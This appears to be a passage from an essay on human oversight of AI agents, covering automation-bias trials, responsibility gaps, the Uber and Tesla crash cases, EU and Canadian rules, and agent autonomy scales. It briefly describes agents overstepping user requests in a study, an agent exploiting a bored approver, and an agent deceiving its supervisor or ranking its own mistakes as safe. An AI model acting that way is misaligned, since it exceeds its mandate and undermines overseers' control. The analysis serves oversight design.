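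The most encouraging result for explanations comes from *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026). The study randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases without AI or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4. A step-by-step explanation raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points over no AI, and by 7.2 points over a diagnosis with no explanation. A ranked list of five possible diagnoses helped much less. When the list's first suggestion was wrong, radiologists followed it in 63% to 80% of cases, compared with 25% to 31% when they saw a single wrong diagnosis without an explanation. Listing alternatives seems to have made the top answer look more carefully considered, rather than encouraging doubt.

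Part of the benefit came from better advice, since GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it did not. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where the AI was equally right or wrong in every format, the explanations had no significant effect. That comparison left out many of the cases where explanations could have helped most, so it is still unclear whether the explanations themselves help.

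Telling people which AI recommendations to check has worked better. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 physicians trained in AI each judged six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations were deliberately wrong. One group also learned how accurate ChatGPT was on a benchmark and saw a traffic light for each recommendation, based on ratings by three other AI models. This group scored 7.6 points higher, with a confidence interval of 1.4 to 13.9 points, so the benefit could be slight or large. The traffic lights also depended on AI, so a green light would mislead physicians if all three models shared ChatGPT's mistake.

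Standing permission rules, a remedy that sounds equally sensible, failed when Yan (2026) tested them in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* In the study, which took about 11 minutes on average, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day. The assistant attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. One group approved or refused every action. Another first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

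The group that decided on every action blocked 59.6% of the excessive ones, about 20 percentage points more than the group that wrote rules. The rules group had chosen "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules, so most decisions still came back to its members. They approved 67% of the excessive actions they were asked about, compared with 40% in the other group. Perhaps writing the rules made people feel they had already taken precautions. The comparison is not quite fair, because Yan recruited extra people for the rules group after the random assignment. Not every approval was an oversight failure either, since many people may have been glad for the assistant to call the airport about their flight.

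The result complicates, but does not refute, the view that people can control a system by setting limits in advance. A "never" rule blocked everything it covered, but people who can set such firm limits may prefer to put off the decision, and then decide less carefully.

Reminding people that the system can fail helps them catch errors, at least briefly. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, when a hidden defect came right after a task the agent had visibly failed, participants resolved it in 12 of 24 cases. When one correct task came in between, they resolved it in one of 11. The overall success rate rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after participants had seen how their earlier solutions performed, though practice may account for some of that rise.

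Asking people less often might also help. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires with each request and finds that referring more actions to her can make a system less safe. This result was calculated, not tested on people, but it fits the decline among Anthropic's testers. Anthropic also found that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes but only 3% of its individual requests. The two figures do not measure the same thing, since people often reject a plan because they want something different, but they suggest that people engage more when a question is about what they want.

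*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends other remedies that these experiments did not try: regular practice without AI, rotation between tasks, and reviewers who gain nothing from approving the work. The last directly addresses pressure to agree, which better screens would not reduce.

### Where oversight improved results

The strongest evidence that people overseeing software can catch its errors comes from a real workplace. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) studied a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where software gave staff a risk score for each call. A technical fault had made some of the scores wrong. Staff were less likely to follow the software when its score was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. They could see other information about the family, so they had something to compare the score with.

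Pathologists also did well in a randomised trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026). Across 5,264 observations, AI assistance improved diagnoses more often than it harmed them, and accuracy fell in only 32 cases (0.6%). But the model was wrong only 120 times. In 12 of those cases, pathologists adopted its error and the result met the trial's strict definition of harm. That is 0.2% of all observations but 10% of the cases in which the model was wrong, which is still far less than the mammography experiment would suggest.

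People and AI can also complement each other when neither is checking the other. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a comparison of more than 40,000 diagnoses of about 2,100 written cases, in which mixed groups of people and AI systems were more accurate than groups of either alone. The people and AI systems made different mistakes, which tended to cancel out. That benefit depends on people reaching their own conclusions, which a doctor who has already read the AI's answer may no longer do.

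These results suggest that a useful supervisor needs evidence or opinions that don't come from the system. The hotline staff had evidence the software did not, and the doctors in the mixed groups had opinions of their own. The payments reviewer would have independent evidence if she phoned a supplier about changed bank details before looking at the agent's recommendation. She would gain much less by reading the agent's own summary of an invoice more carefully.

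### Errors too rare to study

These experiments don't show how often people would catch a rare catastrophic error. Researchers plant errors often because they need enough of them to measure how many people catch. Suggestions were wrong for 12 of 40 mammograms and three of six diagnostic cases, and the simulated assistant overstepped in seven of its 18 actions. People who see that many errors have more reason to stay alert than someone who has seen none for a year.

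Suppose the payments agent makes a ruinous mistake once in 100,000 payments. Researchers would have to follow three million payments, or more than four years of the company's business, to observe 30 such mistakes. Even 30 would give only a rough estimate of how many the reviewer catches, and by then the company would probably have replaced both the agent and the reviewer. Planting errors in live work, as some auditors do, would produce results faster, but only for the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant.

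A catastrophe might be easier to notice than an ordinary error, since a payment of £10 million stands out on a list of small invoices. But it might also consist of many payments that each look normal, and a person approving them one at a time is unlikely to notice it. Better agents will not necessarily be easier to supervise. If they make fewer but more convincing mistakes, the supervisor will have less practice in finding errors and less reason to expect any.

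## Whether people with little control can fairly be held responsible

If people who supervise AI systems miss many of the errors, they may still have had too little power over the outcome to be blamed fairly for the resulting harm. There may also be nobody else who deserves the blame.

### The argument that nobody is responsible

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, named the problem. He begins with ordinary machines, where responsibility goes to the person who had control. The user learns from the manual what the machine will do, and by using it as directed she accepts responsibility for the results. If the machine does something else, the maker is responsible. For example, someone who burns down his house with a candle is solely to blame, unless the candle exploded, in which case its maker is.

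Machines that learn while in use upset this arrangement. Matthias imagines a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. Nobody gave the lift a wrong instruction. Its maker might be able to prove that waiting times would fall in the long run, but could not have predicted this particular wait, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make some errors. The argument runs roughly as follows:

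1. It is fair to hold a person responsible for a harm only if she had enough control over its cause, which includes knowing the relevant facts and being able to act differently.
2. Nobody has that much control over some of the things a learning machine does.
3. The machine cannot be responsible itself.
4. Therefore, nobody is responsible for some of the harm that such machines do.

A system that stops learning before its release can raise the same problem if its makers cannot predict what it will do in a new situation.

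Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about war in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagines an aircraft, flown by an advanced AI, that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons, perhaps because guarding them would be too great a burden. The programmers may have warned the army that this could happen, and once the aircraft learns from experience, they have no more control over its choices than parents have over those of their adult children. The commander accepted a risk by deploying it, but the more autonomously the aircraft chooses its targets, the less fair it is to blame her for what it chooses. Punishing the aircraft would make no sense unless it could suffer in a way that moved people as human suffering does.

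Sparrow adds the moral premise that armies owe it to their enemies to ensure that someone can take responsibility for killing them. He concludes that using such weapons would be unfair either to the victims or to the officer who took the blame.

Whether someone can fairly be held responsible depends largely on how much control is enough. Sparrow accepts that commanders remained responsible for the weapons in use when he wrote, which, like artillery, could miss. He compares more independent weapons to child soldiers, who make their own choices but are too young to be responsible for them. That comparison partly weakens his argument, because most people would blame a commander who sent children into battle, both for sending them and for much of what they did there, although she did not choose their victims.

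### The person who absorbs the blame

In practice, people often find someone to blame too easily. In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described what she calls the *moral crumple zone*, a person who takes the blame when a system fails despite having had little control over it. This protects the technology and the organisation behind it, as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by collapsing in a crash.

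One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. The operators made it worse by reducing the flow of cooling water, but a light on their panel had suggested that a valve was closed when it was stuck open. Another is the 2009 crash of an Air France flight into the Atlantic. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots, who had little practice flying by hand at high altitude, lost control. Elish argues that public accounts of both accidents concentrated on the operators' mistakes and neglected the design of the systems they were using.

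Nominal control can therefore be worse than none. Suppose the payments agent sends £50,000 that the company owes a small supplier to the wrong account, and the supplier cannot pay its staff. If nobody had reviewed the payment, the company would have to ask why it trusted the agent. But because a reviewer is on record as approving it, the company can discipline her for missing an error she had 14.4 seconds to find. It can then leave everything else as it was, giving her replacement no more time than she had.

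An operator who lacks the information to judge a recommendation cannot know when to intervene (Veluwenkamp, 2022), so blaming her for failing to do so is unfair. But an operator who had the information and ignored it can fairly be held responsible, even if her employer wants someone to blame.

### Three replies to the argument

Some philosophers deny that there is a responsibility gap. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* argues that Sparrow's picture of a machine that makes decisions but is not responsible for them is incoherent. If the machine really makes decisions, it is responsible for them, and if it does not, its apparent choices are really those of the people who designed or deployed it. Child soldiers are a good counterexample, since they make decisions without being fully responsible for them.

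A better way to deny the gap is to look at who accepted the risk. Suppose tests show that the payments agent sends one payment in 10,000 to the wrong account, about one every five days, and the finance director decides this is tolerable. She chose to run that risk, though she did not choose the supplier who lost £50,000. If the true rate is ten times higher because an engineer tested the agent carelessly, the engineer is at fault. If everybody was careful and the rate was reasonable, the loss was an accident.

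Matthias grants that societies already accept some accidents for which nobody is responsible. His example is a vehicle on Mars that falls into a hole while a technician steers it by radio, with a 20-minute delay and a sandstorm blocking the view. Nobody is responsible, and everyone shares the cost. Sparrow would reply that accidents in war are regrettable exceptions, whereas a weapon that typically leaves nobody responsible is unacceptable. That seems right for a weapon that often kills the wrong people, but less convincing for one that has been honestly tested and does so very rarely.

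Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible for everything done in a war, but they propose that a person of sufficiently high standing accept that responsibility in advance. She would write what they call a "blank check" for the machine's actions, even if she had no other causal link to them. In return, she would have the prestige of her office.

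This is more demanding than naming a reviewer, because the person who signs is senior, consents and gets something for it. Still, consent cannot make her guilty. If a man agrees to serve his brother's prison sentence, his brother is still the one who committed the crime. An advance promise works better for debts, as when people guarantee each other's loans, and for offices whose holders resign over mistakes they did not make. A company could also easily abuse the arrangement by putting the promise in the contract of its most junior operator, who has no power to prevent the machine from being used.

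The philosopher John Danaher argued in 2022 that some responsibility gaps are welcome. He was thinking of tragic choices, such as a doctor's decision about which of two patients gets the only ventilator. Whatever she does, she fails someone with a strong claim on her help. She can pretend there was a right answer, live with having chosen, or delegate the choice. Danaher thinks delegating some of these choices to machines could spare people a heavy moral and psychological burden.

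Letting software choose between two patients may be a kindness to the doctor, but a patient's family can still fairly ask why the software's designers weighed the patients as they did. Danaher's argument also applies only to choices that are really tragic. A hospital that bought too few ventilators to save money has made an ordinary bad decision, and leaving the choice of patient to software should not hide that.

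### Blame, payment and explanation

Matthias says he will mostly treat moral and legal responsibility together, which makes the gap look wider than it is. The three kinds of responsibility at issue require different amounts of control.

*Blame* is the judgement that somebody did wrong, and it can justify punishment. It requires the most control. A person can be blamed only if she knew or should have known about the risk and had a reasonable chance to act differently. She need not have foreseen the exact harm. A drunk driver, for example, can be blamed even though he did not know whom he would hit.

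*Liability* is the duty to pay for harm. The law often makes employers pay for their employees' mistakes, even mistakes the employers could not have prevented, and it can treat the owners of machines the same way. Where liability depends on carelessness, the carelessness may have happened long before the harm. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after a chatbot on its website misinformed him about fares for bereaved travellers. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate.

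The *duty to explain* requires knowledge, not power over the outcome. An accident investigator can explain a crash she could not have prevented, and an operator who can stop a machine may not know why it failed. People expect an account when something goes wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the more complex the system, the harder it is to say who was responsible.

Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) told states that meaningful responsibility and accountability are possible only with meaningful human control. This claim is plausible for blame but not for liability, since a treaty could require a state to compensate every victim of a weapon that nobody controlled.

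### The safety driver in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez sat alone behind the wheel, and her job was to take over if the software made a mistake.

The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to expect people to cross outside crosswalks. Uber had also disabled Volvo's built-in emergency braking and programmed the software to delay its emergency response by one second, to avoid braking for false alarms. The car sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before it hit her, too late for anyone to respond.

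Vasquez had been looking at her phone. The Board named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause, but also listed Uber's poor assessment of risks, weak supervision of its operators and failure to guard against their complacency. A few months before the crash, Uber had reduced the crew of each car from two people to one.

Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks. In 2019 a prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against the company. Vasquez was the only person charged. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

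The Uber safety driver was only partly a moral crumple zone. She could steer and brake, she knew she was supposed to watch the road, and an attentive driver could probably have avoided the crash. She had little control, but enough to deserve some blame. However, Uber had made her attention the last safeguard and done little to support it. She bore all the blame in the criminal courts, although the people who designed the test shared responsibility for the failure.

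The case gives little support to the idea of a responsibility gap. The software's behaviour surprised people, but investigators could trace it to decisions about pedestrians, brakes and staffing. People could have answered for those decisions, but prosecutors did not charge them. Having someone promise in advance to take responsibility would not have helped either, because the person who had accepted the duty to intervene had the least say over those decisions.

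### Dividing the fault in *Benavides v. Tesla*

A civil jury can divide fault between a driver and a manufacturer. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving home through Key Largo, Florida, in a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on. Autopilot only assists drivers, who have to keep watching the road. McGee dropped his phone and bent down to pick it up. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked car, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

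McGee had more than nominal control. He acknowledged that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). At his speed, that gave him about 11 seconds before he reached it. He knew that he, not the car, was responsible for stopping at signs. He had also pressed the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control's limit of 45 miles an hour.

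The order also records facts that count against Tesla. The car detected the stop sign, the parked vehicle and a pedestrian but did not warn McGee. Tesla's manual restricted the automatic steering to highways and limited-access roads, yet drivers could switch it on elsewhere. In three months McGee had 23 "strikeouts", in which the car turned Autopilot off because he was not paying attention. He could turn it back on by shifting into park and then into drive. Tesla recorded all this but did not significantly restrict his use of the system. Tesla had also said in an earlier advertisement that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons". That comes close to describing a moral crumple zone, although there is no evidence that McGee saw the advertisement.

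In August 2025 the jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It set compensation at about $129 million, of which Tesla owed roughly $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. Benavides's family had also sued McGee, who settled for an undisclosed sum, as Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes. The jurors were judging fault, so their percentages don't measure how much control each side had.

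Tesla (2025) argued in a motion that McGee was the sole cause of the injuries. Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, saying that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed to the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) still listed the case as pending in August 2026. Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the appeals court to throw out the judgment or at least cut the punitive damages to about $128 million, three times the compensation Tesla owes.

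In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit* (2026), business groups argue that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash. They say that Florida law does not require foolproof products, and that manufacturers will leave out new safety features if a reckless driver's misuse can cost them hundreds of millions of dollars. They have a point about causation, since an expert for the victims conceded that McGee might have crashed without Autopilot. But Tesla could have locked drivers out of Autopilot for longer after a strikeout without adding a sensor. According to the Marquette article, one of the victims' experts thought this would have prevented the crash.

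The punitive damages are the part of the verdict closest to blame. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to deserve them, and points out that the jury held the driver primarily responsible. But a manufacturer can be seriously at fault for how it designed and sold a car even when the driver is mostly at fault for the crash, so the driver's larger share does not settle whether Tesla's conduct was bad enough to punish. The appeals court may decide that question differently from the jury.

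The case also shows that a driver may be able to explain only part of a failure. McGee could say why he had looked down, but not what the car had detected. The families depended on Tesla for that information. Electrek reports that the judge sanctioned the company in October 2025 after an independent researcher recovered crash data that Tesla had told the families did not exist.

### What thin control can support

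Even a little control is easily enough for liability. The company still owes its supplier the £50,000 that the agent sent to the wrong account, and the law could also make it pay for the consequences, whether or not anybody could have caught the mistake. Limits on the agent help keep the bill small enough for the company or its insurer to pay, but they don't determine who owes the money.

Thin control supports only part of the duty to explain. The company can use its records to tell the supplier which limits applied, who set them and who approved the payment. To explain why the agent chose that account, it also needs someone who understands the agent, which is a thicker form of control. If only the software firm has that knowledge, the company should secure access to it by contract, so that the person who answers for the agent can explain its choice.

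Whether a person deserves blame depends on what they had the power to do. The reviewer deserves blame if the supplier phoned to warn her about the wrong account and she let the payment go out anyway. In that case she had the information, the time and a stop switch, and she did not need to understand the agent to use them. But she does not deserve blame for missing one wrong account number among 2,000 payments when she had 14.4 seconds to check each. The finance director who set that pace is a better candidate for blame, having had time to think about the decision and the means to calculate how little time it left for each payment.

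Suppose instead that the finance director had tested the agent properly, set sensible limits and given the reviewer enough time for the doubtful cases, and the agent had still misdirected the money in a way nobody could reasonably have foreseen. Nobody would then be to blame. This is a real responsibility gap, but a much smaller one than Matthias described, because the company can still pay the supplier and explain what went wrong. Most people could accept that when the loss is £50,000. If the agent had been a weapon that killed a family, many would not accept it, and in their view thin control would have failed even though everyone had used it well.

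## How much control a given system needs

Lawyers, governments and computer scientists have tried to write rules for how much control a system needs. Some of these rules require strict control by default and allow exceptions, some match control to each system's risk, and others leave the choice to the system's developer.

### Strict control unless states agree otherwise

In 2021 the lawyer Daniele Amoroso and the philosopher Guglielmo Tamburrini proposed a rule for weapons. They argue that the people who control a weapon must stop it from hitting civilians when it malfunctions, be answerable in a criminal court if it breaks the law, and make life-and-death decisions themselves, because a machine is not a moral agent. Davidovic separates such purposes because they can call for different arrangements of control, but Amoroso and Tamburrini want every arrangement to serve all three.

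Some writers reject any single level of control for all weapons. The Dutch government held that commanders can exercise meaningful control when they plan an attack. On that view, a commander could launch Israel's Harpy, which can circle for up to nine hours looking for enemy radars, and have no further control over it, even if a radar moved next to a school. But a ban on all autonomy would rule out Iron Dome, which shoots down incoming rockets and which few people object to.

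Their own rule has a strict default. A person chooses each target, either unaided or from options that a program suggests, and starts the attack. These are the top two of Sharkey's five levels. States can agree to accept less control for a particular type of weapon and use, through what Amoroso and Tamburrini call bridge rules. Each one sets conditions (what the weapon attacks, where it operates and how it works) and the control that people must keep when those conditions hold. They suggest these exceptions:

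- **A supervisor with a veto** may be enough for weapons that only defend against objects, such as incoming missiles.
- **Approval of a target that the weapon proposes** may be enough if planners have already chosen the target and the operator only has to confirm that nothing important has changed. It may also be enough for attacks on people or crewed vehicles where there are no civilians, as on the high seas or in a desert.
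- **No human involvement after launch** is acceptable only if the area and time are so narrow that the choice of targets is still really the commander's.

Weapons that loiter, learn or fly in swarms are harder to predict, so they should normally stay under the default.

The Royal Air Force once imposed strict human control on itself. An early version of its Brimstone missile could only find targets on its own, which was incompatible with the rules of engagement in Afghanistan. In 2007 the air force urgently asked for a modification that let a person pick the target with a laser. This shows that one air force found strict control practical in one campaign, though it might have accepted the original missile against tanks on an open plain.

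The ICRC's proposal also distinguishes between weapons, but it bans two kinds and limits the rest. The ICRC would allow an unforeseen kind of weapon within those limits, while Amoroso and Tamburrini would keep it under the default until states agreed otherwise. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)* (2025) proposes a simpler division. It would prohibit weapons with humans out of the loop but accept some with humans on the loop, under restrictive conditions.

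The strict default puts the burden of proof on whoever wants less control, which makes sense when mistakes can kill people. It also lets any state veto any exception, so an army with a good new interceptor might need its rivals' permission to use it. If the default were in force, deadlock over exceptions would at least preserve strict control. But states would first have to adopt it, and in November 2026 they could not agree even to negotiate binding rules.

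Some of the suggested exceptions also seem too generous, because herders and migrants cross deserts and fishing boats work on the high seas. Sharkey rejects having a person approve a single proposed target because it encourages automation bias. Amoroso and Tamburrini rely on training and understandable explanations to prevent that bias, but the experiments on explanations have had mixed results.

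### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act applies a sliding scale to systems that it classes as high-risk. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, oversight must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The company that provides the system must build in the necessary measures, identify measures for its customers to take, or do both. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee the system must be able to:

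- understand what it can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to notice when something goes wrong;
- stay aware that they may rely on its output too much;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop it in such a way that it comes to a halt in a safe state.

The last two abilities amount to thin control. Understanding the system and interpreting its output are thicker forms of control, although nobody has to judge every decision. Awareness of automation bias is probably the weakest safeguard on the list, because a warning of this kind did not stop the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment from following a biased AI.

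If software identifies somebody from a distance, for example by their face, the act requires at least two competent people to confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it. If each of them wrongly confirmed one false match in five, and their mistakes were independent, both would wrongly confirm one in 25. But the same blurred photograph may mislead both, so the gain would be smaller. The act also lets EU or national lawmakers waive the second check if they consider it disproportionate in policing, migration, border control or asylum, where people can lose their liberty because of a false match.

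Companies do not have to comply with Article 14 yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted that July, postponed it because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in listed sensitive areas, such as employment and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to AI that is a regulated product or a safety component of one. The amendments did not change the wording of Article 14.

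The European Union left some large exceptions to its oversight requirements. A system already on the market before its compliance date has to comply only if its design changes significantly, so a company could release a model in November 2027 and keep selling it unchanged. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. The Commission may also limit the requirements for certain products if other product law protects people at least as well.

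The act does not specify how much oversight is commensurate with a given risk. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain only which systems are high-risk, and the Commission has promised separate guidelines on the requirements themselves. Until it publishes them, companies reading the same text could hire very different numbers of overseers.

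Article 14 probably does not cover an agent that only pays suppliers, because the law firm Arthur Cox's list of the sensitive areas does not include ordinary business payments. It could well cover an agent that decides who receives welfare benefits. The draft guidelines would also treat a general-purpose agent as high-risk if its seller promoted it for almost any use and did not clearly exclude high-risk ones. Arthur Cox notes that adding a human reviewer would not take a system out of the high-risk category, because a reviewer does not change the system's purpose.

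### Canada's four levels

Canada has a more definite rule for its own federal departments. The 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires officials to assess an automated system before using it and place it on one of four levels. At the first two levels, a decision's effects are usually short-term and likely to be reversible, and the system may decide without direct human involvement. At the third level, the effects can be ongoing and difficult to reverse, and at the fourth they are often irreversible and perpetual. At both the third and fourth levels, people must be able to intervene at specific points, and a person must make the final decision.

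According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive also covers systems that only assist an official who makes the final decision, so departments cannot avoid it by having an official sign off on each decision.

This is much easier to apply than a duty to be "commensurate", but the directive sets no minimum time for each decision, so an official can make a final decision in two seconds. The directive deals with this partly through training. It requires none at the first level, but at the fourth level training must be recurring and departments must be able to verify that staff have completed it.

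Liu and Xu propose a similar rule with three tiers. Under it, AI makes low-risk decisions such as data entry, suggests moderate-risk decisions under human supervision, and only supports a human decision-maker in high-risk ones. They count content moderation as moderate-risk, which would put it under human supervision, though a large platform may remove more posts in an hour than its staff could read in a month.

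### From operator to observer

Designers of AI agents have begun to define autonomy by what the user still does. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes five user roles. It uses "operator" more narrowly than usual, to mean a user who directs the work throughout.

| User's role | Who leads | How the user can intervene | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | The user plans, and the agent helps on request | Controls the whole workflow | High-stakes expert work, or learning a skill |
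| 2. Collaborator | User and agent plan and share the work | Edits the plan or takes over the agent's work at any time | Tasks the agent cannot do reliably, or that people value doing themselves |
| 3. Consultant | The agent plans and acts, and asks for advice | Pauses the agent and requests changes | Work that depends on the user's knowledge or preferences |
| 4. Approver | The agent asks only when it is stuck or an action is consequential | Approves or rejects | Many small decisions with low stakes |
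| 5. Observer | The agent decides everything | Reads the logs and can use an emergency off-switch | Closed test environments, or work that people make worse by intervening |

Feng and colleagues argue that a developer can choose an agent's level of autonomy separately from its ability, so a better agent need not have more freedom. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while a simple calculator program may run all day unsupervised.

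But the scale measures how much a person is involved, not whether their control is thin or thick. If the payments reviewer has to approve every payment, the agent counts as having very little autonomy, even though she barely understands what she approves. Moving up a level may also make little difference to the risk. Feng and colleagues compare an agent that can earn money by itself with one that needs a single easy approval to do the same, and conclude that the risks are similar.

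They acknowledge a further weakness in the approver level. The agent has to recognise which actions are consequential, and if it misses one, its user may never see it. An agent with bad aims could also exploit a bored user to get riskier actions approved.

Feng and colleagues suggest that an outside body certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate, given its model, tools and surroundings. A new tool could invalidate the certificate. They also propose measuring how much help an agent needs. Testers would first let it work alone, then add approvals, then advice, until it succeeded often enough.

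That is the reverse of Amoroso and Tamburrini's procedure, since it starts with no human involvement and adds only as much as success requires. It is a sensible way to find out how much human help an accurate result takes, but it cannot show how much involvement people need to be answerable for that result, because it would require no human involvement for an agent that passed every test alone.

*Defining AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes scales based on the user's role from scales based on the agent's role or on its performance. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) defines five levels by what an agent has the authority to do: carry out a task, break it into parts, start it, or change how people and agents work together. The same agent can have different levels for different tasks, so the payments company might let its agent pay invoices but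 never let it add a supplier to the approved list.

Companies are likely to learn about these scales through risk frameworks. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts the five user roles and calls for stricter governance at the higher levels. However, its summary of the observer role mentions only monitoring and omits the off-switch included in the original. A company that built its system from the summary might leave out the off-switch, which is the observer's only control.

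### Factors that pull in different directions

Most of these rules consider how bad a mistake would be, and several also consider whether anyone could undo it. Canada combines the two in one level, but severity and reversibility don't always go together. Wrongly refusing a benefit may be a disaster for a family even though the office can repay the money later. An email that reveals a customer's address may do little harm, but nobody can recall it. Irreversible actions need a check beforehand, while for reversible ones a quick and reliable appeal may do more good than a hurried approval, if the person can survive the wait.

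Speed and severity conflict most directly. A severe risk is a reason to involve a person, but if it develops quickly, that person has no time to think. Amoroso and Tamburrini accept less human control over missile defences, partly because the targets are objects rather than people. A rule that a human must make every high-risk decision allows no such exception, so someone would have to approve each shock from an implanted defibrillator.

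Unpredictability is a reason for closer control, but it also makes control harder, because a supervisor who does not know how a system normally behaves cannot easily tell when it is going wrong. Amoroso and Tamburrini would therefore put a person back in charge of choosing targets. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)* disagrees in part, arguing that weapons that learn may still be acceptable despite their unpredictability if their use is restricted enough. That seems right where the restrictions work whatever the weapon does, for example when it carries little fuel and is used over an empty sea.

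The rules give the least guidance on how far people can trust a system's values. If an agent might deceive its supervisor, requiring her to approve more of its actions may not help, because she would be relying on the agent's own account of what it intends to do. Distrust is therefore a reason to put strong thin control in place first, such as a spending limit set at the bank, and only then to add more human judgement.

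Under Article 14, greater autonomy is a reason for more oversight. If autonomy means acting without the user's involvement, as Feng and colleagues define it, the law seems to require more user involvement in systems designed to work with less of it. This conflict disappears if oversight can also consist of limits, monitoring and tests. A company could then remove the person who approves each action, but it would have to replace her with safeguards of comparable strength.

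### 160 careful checks or 2,000 hasty ones

The payments agent shows what such a trade might look like. The numbers are invented. The agent makes 2,000 payments a day, ten of them faulty, and one reviewer has eight hours to review them. She can glance at every payment for 14.4 seconds, or she can spend three minutes on each of the 160 that look riskiest and let the rest go out unseen, as long as no unseen payment exceeds €5,000.

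| | All 2,000, hastily | The riskiest 160, carefully |
|---|---|---|
| Time for each check | 14.4 seconds | 3 minutes |
| Faults among the payments she checks | 10 | 6 |
| Share of those faults she catches | 20% | 90% |
| Faults caught on an average day | 2 | 5.4 |
| Faults missed among the payments she checks | 8 | 0.6 |
| Faults in payments nobody checks | 0 | 4 |
| Most that the unchecked faults can cost | – | €20,000 |

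She catches more than twice as many faults by carefully reviewing 8% of the payments as by glancing at all of them. The result depends most on how well the company picks that 8%. If it chose 160 payments at random, they would contain 0.8 faults on average and she would catch 0.72, fewer than by glancing at everything. Careful review catches more only if the selection includes at least three of the ten faults. The company should not leave the selection to the agent alone, since the agent may rank its own mistakes as safe.

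The time each check takes matters more than the 90% catch rate. If the catch rate fell to 39%, the rate at which Dissanayake and colleagues' participants fixed hidden defects in code, she would still catch 2.3 faults. If each check took nine minutes, she could make only 53 checks, and if those contained just two of the faults, she would catch 1.8 even with a 90% catch rate.

The €5,000 cap on unchecked payments does much to limit losses, but every larger payment must then be among the 160 she checks each day, so on a day with 200 large invoices, 40 have to wait. The cap limits the daily loss from four unchecked faults to €20,000 only if each fault is a separate payment. A supplier could split a false claim into many small invoices, so the company also needs a daily limit for each supplier. The cap does not cover the faults she misses among the payments she checks, about three every five working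 days. If those averaged €50,000, they would cost €30,000 a day, more than the €20,000 maximum for the unchecked ones.

The easiest assumption to miss is that there is only one reviewer. Spending three minutes on every payment would take 100 hours a day, which is enough work for 13 reviewers. If they all stayed equally alert, they would catch nine of the ten faults, 3.6 more than one reviewer does. The 12 extra reviewers would cost €3,600 a day at €300 each, so they would pay for themselves if the average fault cost more than €1,000. A company that says it has no time to check every payment may not have compared these costs.

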